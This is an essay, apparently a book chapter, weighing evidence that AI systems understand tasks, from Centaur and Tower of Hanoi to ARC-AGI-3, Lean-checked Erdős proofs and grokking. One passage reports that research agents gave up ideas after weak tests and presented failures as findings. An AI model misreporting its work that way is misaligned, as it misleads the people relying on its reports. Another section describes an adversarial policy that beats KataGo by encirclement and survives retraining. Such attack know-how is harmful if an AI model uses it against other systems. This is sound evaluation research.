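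*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on written records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Only the tokens for the participants' choices counted towards the loss. On participants held back from training, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the choice a person actually made, so Centaur typically gave that choice a probability of about 64%, and the cognitive models gave it about 57%.

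Centaur also did well on altered experiments. Its training data included a game about spaceships searching other planets for treasure. When a new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than plain Llama or a cognitive model. The same was true when a third option was added to a two-option game.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, which appeared online in December 2025, suspected that Centaur was exploiting statistical cues in the records. They took the four tasks on which it had done best. One was a gardening game, in which people learn from points which trees to plant in which garden. They altered the text in three ways:

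- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each turn.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices, leaving only a string of letters.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.

When the instructions were missing or misleading, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the string of letters, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions. But on every task, it predicted choices significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it was using the information they had removed. They suggested that the original wording may have helped because it resembled the training data.

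The order to output J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers who made Centaur trained it to predict participants, not to obey instructions. Imagine a psychologist reading a record that begins with an order always to press J. If the participant has pressed I for half the trees so far, she will not predict J for the next one. She understands the order perfectly well and can tell that the participant isn't following it. (According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, the order was "Please choose option A" and Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. In the paper the letter was J, and a good prediction was one that matched the person's choice, right or wrong.)

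The string of letters is a better test, since it contains no task to understand. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can exploit these habits without knowing what the choices are about. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that much of Centaur's advantage came from these sequences of choices, and that without them it did worse than the cognitive models on some tasks. So beating the cognitive models does not show that Centaur understands the experiments, though these tests do not rule out some understanding. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do "shift the burden of proof".

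Other critics had objected that Centaur could recall far too many digits and respond faster than any person, as O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science*. These abilities are faults in a model of human memory, but they are irrelevant to whether the system understands what it is doing.

### The same puzzle with more pieces

A tester can also keep the rules the same and make the puzzle longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the nine onto it. Moving the nine is the same problem with one disk fewer. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Someone who understands this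 method knows that it also works for a taller stack, though it takes more moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models this puzzle and three others at increasing sizes, and took 25 answers from each model at each size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

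One of the puzzles, River Crossing, was impossible at its larger sizes. In it, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, pointed out that the puzzle cannot be solved for six or more pairs with a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues had used such a boat for these sizes and scored the models as failing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the mistake. It states that *N* pairs can cross in a boat for *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, so the failures with six or more are not evidence about the models.

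Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of answers, but this explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi results less well. At about ten tokens a move, the 64,000-token limit is enough for twelve disks. Most of the models had collapsed before nine disks, though an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged the discrepancy and suggested that the models ended their answers early, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested the same puzzle and found that no answer reached its 30,000-token limit and that running out of tokens was not the main reason for failure.

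A better explanation is that small errors add up. If a solver makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never notices a mistake, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of moves. That gives 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and almost nothing for ten. Accuracy can therefore collapse on larger puzzles even if the solver is just as reliable on each move. This would also explain why an explicit algorithm didn't help, since the difficulty would lie in carrying out the steps rather than finding them. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that difficulty depends not only on length but also on how many moves are available at each step and how local their effects are.

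Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves required. Nearly all the programs worked, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. The models could therefore state a method that covers every size, but they may have memorised it rather than worked it out, because the standard program appears in many textbooks. A fairer test would ask for a program after changing a rule, for instance by forbidding moves between two of the pegs.

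### Correct definitions, wrong applications

A model that writes a correct program but gets the moves wrong can state a method without reliably carrying it out. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap between defining concepts and using them. They asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to recognise, produce and edit examples. The models nearly always defined the concepts well but often failed to apply them. For example, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

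Exams for people often rely on a few well-chosen questions, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who defines a rhyme scheme correctly can usually spot one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that such exams are valid for a language model only if it misunderstands in the same ways people do. Otherwise the model may define a concept correctly but be unable to use it. On Alison Hills's account of understanding, such a model has only some of the abilities that understanding requires.

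The obvious objection is that applying a concept can take skills that defining it does not. Plenty of people can explain what a sonnet is and would write a bad one. That objection fits the writing tasks better than the recognition tasks, which need little beyond the concept itself. It also fails to explain why models sometimes rejected their own examples. When GPT-4o examined its completed poem, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme, so it had the knowledge it needed and had not used it when writing. (Whether a model's account of its own working is true is a separate question.)

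### A champion with a blind spot

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than any human professional. Players take turns to place stones, and a group is captured when the opponent's stones fill every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program won most games, though it did not play Go well. It let KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not seriously try to save the ring until it was too late. Human players learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

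The same rules of capture apply to a ring of stones as to any other group, so a player who understands those rules can see that the ring is in danger. KataGo had presumably learned to judge a group's safety in ways that worked in ordinary games, where large rings are rare. KataGo resembles the cow classifier that relies on grass, except that KataGo's methods were good enough to beat every professional.

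KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested the retrained program and two other defences, one of which used a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were further versions of the encirclement. Retraining had therefore removed particular instances of the weakness but not the underlying weakness. Later versions of KataGo may have overcome it.

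The attacker could play an enormous number of games against an opponent that never changed, an advantage nobody has over a human player. If researchers could do the same with a frozen copy of a grandmaster, they might well find a blind spot too. The weakness itself is therefore less significant than the fact that it persisted through training meant to fix it.

### People fail such tests too

People have gaps in their understanding that they do not notice. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters, and then to explain step by step how some of them worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to write the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who uses a zip every day but cannot explain it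 has competence with little comprehension, so this gap is not unique to machines. But the illusion does not account for the opposite problem, found in the rhyming test, where models could explain the concept but failed to use it.

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* that machines and people often perform differently because of the test conditions, not because their underlying capacities differ. He recommends giving both comparable limits, or adapting the task to each. A passer-by asked to add 27 and 62 in base 9 immediately, without paper, might well say 89, but with a pencil and a few minutes she could probably get the right answer, 100. Wu and colleagues expect that people would manage most of their altered tasks given enough time, but they did not test any people.

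In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) put the same simple questions to 400 people and seven language models, repeating each question to check for consistency. In one question, John deceived Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the task was to say whether Mary had deceived Lucy. As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4, the best of them, got 83% right, while 51 people made no mistakes. Those 51 were the best eighth of the human sample, so comparing GPT-4 with them leaves out most of the people tested.

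It is hard to compare models and people fairly. The models did better on the same questions when they had to answer in one word than when they could write freely, but the format made no clear difference to people. Some answers also depended on interpretation. After "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", the expected answer to whether Molly was kissed is no, but Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that someone who thinks of kissing as mutual might say yes.

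*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes two ways of judging a model unfairly. One is to conclude from a failed test that the model lacks the ability being tested, without considering obstacles such as the answer format. The other is to dismiss a model's successful method because people would not use it. Before crediting a failing model with the ability, a researcher still has to identify the obstacle, remove it and find out whether performance improves.

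Removing obstacles changes the interpretation of some of these results more than others. The impossible River Crossing puzzles no longer count as evidence. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi still shows that models struggle to carry out long procedures, but it is weak evidence about whether they grasp the method, since few people could make 1,023 moves by hand without a slip. Models also struggle with counterintuitive probability problems, but these exploit intuitions that mislead people too. Models reason less well when premises contradict common sense, and people likewise accept an invalid argument more readily if they believe its conclusion.

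GPT-4's results in bases 8 and 9 are stronger evidence. A programmer may be quicker in base 8, but if she understands how number bases work, she should be able to do base 9 sums with pencil and paper. GPT-4 could write out its working and still got most of the base 9 sums wrong. That is good evidence that this 2023 model had a patchy grasp of addition, and the effect of the worked examples is equally good evidence that it had some grasp.

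KataGo's defeat by encirclement is the hardest result to explain away. The program was playing Go under the usual rules and had the whole board as input, so neither the format nor an unfamiliar instruction can explain the loss. A competent human player who has lost one ring of stones in this way can recognise the danger in a ring of another shape. Extra training on such positions did not reliably give KataGo that ability, which is harder to excuse than losing to a carefully trained opponent.

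## Tests on problems that are new to the system

KataGo lost at a game it had practised on an enormous scale, and most altered tasks still let a system reuse much of what it has already learned. Researchers can reduce this reuse by setting problems that nobody has set before. A system can't have stored the answer to such a problem, but it may have stored a method for solving it. A pupil who knows long division can divide 7,904 by 38 without having seen that problem before, but her success doesn't show whether she could have worked out long division for herself. Similarly, a right answer to a new problem shows that a system either already had a suitable method or could work one out. To tell which, a tester needs some idea of what the system had practised.

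### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks require. Skill alone is a poor measure, because enough practice can produce a skilled system that hardly generalises. Suppose two people win half their games of an unfamiliar card game, one after playing it 10 times and the other after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, provided neither had played anything similar before. The definition also bears on understanding, since someone who grasps why a few examples come out as they do shouldn't need thousands more.

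Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format, the rule is to remove the highest and lowest of several coloured shapes. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the rules of old puzzles should not help.

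ARC-AGI-1 was difficult for AI systems until late 2024, when reasoning models began to solve it. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on it and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests.

The foundation itself doubts that these puzzles were still new to the models. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a check on Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as tables of digits. The model's written reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation inferred that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It also believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on very large numbers of similar puzzles, which a program can generate and check. Each test puzzle would then be new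 to the model, but the type of puzzle would be familiar. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to Chollet's approach, that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, which may change the grid. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The instructions to a model begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so knowing that green means "go" doesn't help. Later levels combine what the player had to discover in earlier ones. Most of the games are private, and the designers made them systematically different from the public ones.

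The score depends on how many actions the system takes. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the system won half the games. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that, of the ten people who tried each game, at least two completed all its levels.

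When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on another.

The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, Astra loses its reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it wrote down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. OpenAI had argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026),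 that these features made a large difference. With them, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

The standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the standard harness. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning on the standard harness. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their own thoughts between moves, and Chaz Firestone advised giving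 people and machines comparable limits.

On the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Its explanation is that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

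Astra learns new games at least as efficiently as people do, by the benchmark's measure. Chollet's definition is stricter because it also takes earlier experience into account. The benchmark counts actions only from the start of each game, so it leaves out what Astra learned in training, including any practice on similar games. Outsiders can't check how much of this practice Astra had. Still, a model that had only memorised other games would have trouble finishing the private games in so few moves, so the result is good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules.

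Its notes support this. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record what each control did and the order in which moves had to be made. One note gives the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces. In a separate trial, Astra could write and run programs while playing a maze game with guards. It wrote one program to find routes, another to predict how the guards would move and a third to compare its predictions with what happened. James Woodward considers predicting the effects of actions central to understanding. But these games are closed and deterministic, which makes such predictions much easier than in most of life. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

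### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it, so Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as give the answer. They tested the models on the 480 test items of ConceptARC and compared them with people who had done the same items.

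In one puzzle the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them by their code numbers and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the rule is fragile. If the input is three colours coded 3, 5, 8, both rules return 5. If the order changes to 5, 3, 8, the middle colour is 3, but Claude's rule still returns 5.

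When the models received the grids as digits and could use programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the items right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. The models' rules were more often about cells, rows and numbers than people's rules, which mentioned objects and shapes more often.

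The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from these figures. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also worked from pictures. When a model receives digits instead, their numerical order is part of the input, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would use it too. The unintended rules show that the models found the concept being tested less often than their scores implied, though using such a rule isn't necessarily a misunderstanding.

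Models can also find the right rule and get the answer wrong. When o3 worked from images, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the items but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%, so its score understated what it had grasped. All this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. That assumption is reasonable, because the answers, right or wrong, matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, but the match doesn't prove that the rules guided the models.

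In a follow-up, *PotARCin*, three of the same researchers (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to use the rule of each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in five ways. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether examples followed it, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid. They had solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but they passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

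Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least one of five different tests in 25.5% of trials, and at least one of five repeats of the same kind of test in 20.2%. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore look like general unreliability, with a smaller part due to the change of task. When a model had written a correct program for a rule and then made a mistake on another test, the mistake usually contradicted its own program. A correct program will disagree with most wrong answers anyway, but the finding does rule out the explanation that the model had merely inferred a different rule. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and they are older than Opus 5 and Astra.

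Results from November 2026 suggest that this unevenness persists in smaller models that anyone can download. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If its errors had been spread at random, the best model would have got all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The models evidently had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one, or none, for many others.

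### Proofs nobody had found

An open problem in mathematics is new in a stronger sense, because nobody knows the answer. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced a set of 68 such problems posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were still open. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before.

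Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI systems on 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI, which released 722 manuscripts that month. The 17 solutions aren't comparable with Astra's 3%, which came from a single attempt at each problem within a fixed budget.

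The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Epoch AI's checker also confirms that the submission proves exactly the given statement, or its negation, and adds no forbidden axioms. A proof that passes is correct unless the checking software is faulty. Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to verify. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. With Lean, a person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem, and Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had translated by machine.

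A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how the prover found it. Something other than luck must have guided the search, since there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 50, and hardly any of them prove anything interesting. The guide might have been a deep idea, or a large stock of standard techniques, with the checker rejecting the attempts that failed. Someone who understands a proof of Pythagoras's theorem can point to the step that needs the right angle and explain what goes wrong without it. Asking a system such questions about its own proof, and then changing the assumptions, would test its comprehension, which the checker does not do.

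Experts' reactions to earlier results show why it matters where a model's ideas come from. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of Astra. By OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the results. OpenAI at first claimed that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that many experts grew frustrated as they read the paper of nearly 250 pages. They said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without citing it properly.

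Poor citation makes a result weaker evidence of originality, although the proof may still be correct and mathematicians routinely build on one another's ideas. OpenAI also had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted. A fixed list such as Bloom's avoids that difficulty, because the failures count too. Even so, Epoch AI judged in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that AI had already made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics. Its example was the unit-distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. An unreleased OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about it in May.

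### Research without an answer key

Most research has no equivalent of the Lean kernel. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. An agent is a model that can use tools and act over many steps. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

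The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors'. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". The other had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

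The agents' automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of going back to a better idea, which resembles GPT-4o's failure to use its knowledge of rhyme. The automated reviewers may not have had good judgement either, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

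Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures, so the original software probably didn't cause them.

### Foresight and borrowed goals

In ARC-AGI-3, Astra searches more like Dennett's intelligent designers, who have the finished product in mind, than like gradient descent. It works out what winning requires, plans a sequence of moves and revises its model when a prediction fails. In Dennett's terms it is at least Popperian, since it tests options on a model before acting. A blind training process evidently produced a system that looks ahead.

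But people supplied much of the direction. They chose the mathematical problems, wrote the formal statements and built the checker. The game designers decided what counted as winning, though they left the player to discover it. A sceptic can compare the checker to the sea that sank Brittany's bad boats. The comparison explains why only correct proofs survive, but not how a system produces a correct one when almost every possible string is worthless.

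A system may also understand a problem that someone else chose for it. A mathematician who solves a problem that Erdős posed, and checks her proof in Lean, may understand it completely. But she hasn't shown that she can tell which problems are worth solving, or when to abandon an approach. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked these abilities, and no exact check could correct their judgement there.

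*ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models succeed where they have enough knowledge of a subject and an exact measure of success. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are evidence against the need for knowledge, while the rejected papers are consistent with the need for an exact measure. But the rejected papers came from Opus 4.8, an older model than Astra, so the contrast may partly reflect the difference between the models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models. If a model that can solve open problems in Lean still gives up on good research ideas after five hours, the lack of an exact measure of success will be the more likely explanation.

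## A small network whose learned rule can be read

In the tests described so far, researchers see only a system's answers and have to infer how it produced them. If a network is small enough, they can work out its method from its weights. The best-known example is a network that learned clock arithmetic.

Clock arithmetic, or modular addition, is ordinary addition that starts again from 0 on reaching a fixed number, called the modulus. A clock has a modulus of 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. With a modulus of 5, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 makes 2 because 7 is 2 more than 5.

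### Success long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill the gaps in tables of such sums, a task they compare to a Sudoku. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 7 comes after 6. The network could learn about a number only from the equations containing it.

In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network learned division with a modulus of 97 from half of the table. (Division undoes multiplication. With a modulus of 5, 3 ÷ 4 is 2, because 4 × 2 makes 8, which is 3 more than 5.) Within 1,000 training steps, it got almost all of the training equations right. On the other half, it hardly improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to do as well. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered this delayed improvement after forgetting to stop a training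 run before going on holiday. Power and colleagues named it grokking, after the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for a deep, alien kind of understanding.

The delay alone is not evidence of a flash of insight, though the name suggests one. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the same delayed success in linear regression, which only fits a weighted sum to data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it from networks trained on arithmetic. They attribute the delay largely to the size of the weights. To find out whether a network has learned anything like a rule, researchers have to look inside it.

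### Numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that added numbers modulo 113. It was a transformer, the type of network used for language models, but with only one layer and about 226,000 weights. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

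By then the network was treating numbers as angles, as a clock face does. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, adds the two angles, and scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to the total. With a modulus of 5, each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before, and the sum 3 + 4 goes like this:

- The number 3 is at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59. The number 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95.
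- The cosine of the total angle is cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*, or (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95), which is −0.81.
- The sine of the total is sin *a* × cos *b* + cos *a* × sin *b*, or (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95), which is 0.59. An angle with this cosine and sine is 144°, two steps round the circle.
- The score of each possible answer is the cosine of the difference between its angle and 144°. It equals 1 when the angles match and is lower otherwise.

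| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its angle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

2 has the highest score, so the network outputs 2. It never has to subtract 5, because a full turn around a circle leads back to the start.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would have almost the same score. The network therefore uses five circles, each with a different step between one number and the next. The steps are 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn, and Nanda and colleagues call the numerators the key frequencies. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the right answer still scores 1, but the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and 0.008 for the wrong one, and the other three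 frequencies widen the gap.

Nobody programmed the network to use school trigonometry. It learned to do so through gradient descent, which only reduced its error on 3,831 pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies from different random starting weights, and all of them learned the same method, though with different frequencies.

### Removing the rule

To test whether the angles inside the network contributed to its answers or were only a by-product, Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internal activity and checked whether its output changed as their account predicted.

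The last layer uses two quantities for each of the five frequencies, a cosine and a sine, ten in all. When Nanda and colleagues removed only these ten from the layer's input, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27. This was worse than guessing, since a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73. When they instead kept the ten and removed everything else, the loss halved, so the rest of the activity had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

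They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's hidden layer with simple formulas made of cosines and sines. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3%. Together these interventions are strong evidence that the network's right answers come from the rule.

### Memorising, building and discarding

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them in copies saved earlier in training. They removed these frequencies from each copy's output and measured its loss on the training pairs. This should do little damage to memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies, but a lot of damage to answers that depend on the rule.

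| Epochs | Training pairs | Other pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Soon all right | Mostly wrong | It memorises answers and makes no use of the key frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | All right | Mostly wrong | The rule gradually takes over from the memorised answers |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | All right | Accuracy rises suddenly | The remains of the memorised answers disappear |

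In the middle phase the ordinary loss hardly changed, but removing the key frequencies hurt the network's performance more and more. The network still answered the training pairs correctly, but it was relying more on the rule and less on memorised answers. Its performance on other pairs improved suddenly only when it discarded what it had memorised, after it had learned most of the rule.

It did so because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which here shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. At that rate, a weight that training did not maintain would halve in about 700 steps. Memorising more pairs takes more weight, but the rule needs the same amount however many pairs there are. Once the rule works, the memorised answers add to the penalty but hardly reduce the error.

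Several results fit this explanation. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network never generalised, and the rule did not begin to form. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, so that memorising carried a large penalty from the start, the network generalised without delay. With a modulus of 53, the whole table has only 2,809 pairs, and the network needed weight decay five times as strong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that the idea that memorised answers compete with a rule also predicted new effects, which experiments then confirmed, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

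Things other than weight decay can also favour the rule. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, though in other experiments they found that it more than halved the data a network needed. Nanda and colleagues also got delayed generalisation by switching off units at random during training. They suspect that instabilities in training can have a similar effect when there is no explicit penalty.

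### Two states behind one score

At epoch 1,400 the network was close to a look-up table, and by epoch 14,000 it had a rule that also worked for pairs it had never trained on. It got every training pair right at both points, so the training score could not be used to distinguish them. Unlike in the experiment with random labels, both states occurred in one network, trained on the same correctly labelled data throughout.

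Late in the middle phase, the score on other pairs was also misleading, but in the opposite direction, because the network's competence, in Chomsky's sense, was ahead of its performance. It still failed on most of those pairs, but removing everything except the key frequencies would have improved its score.

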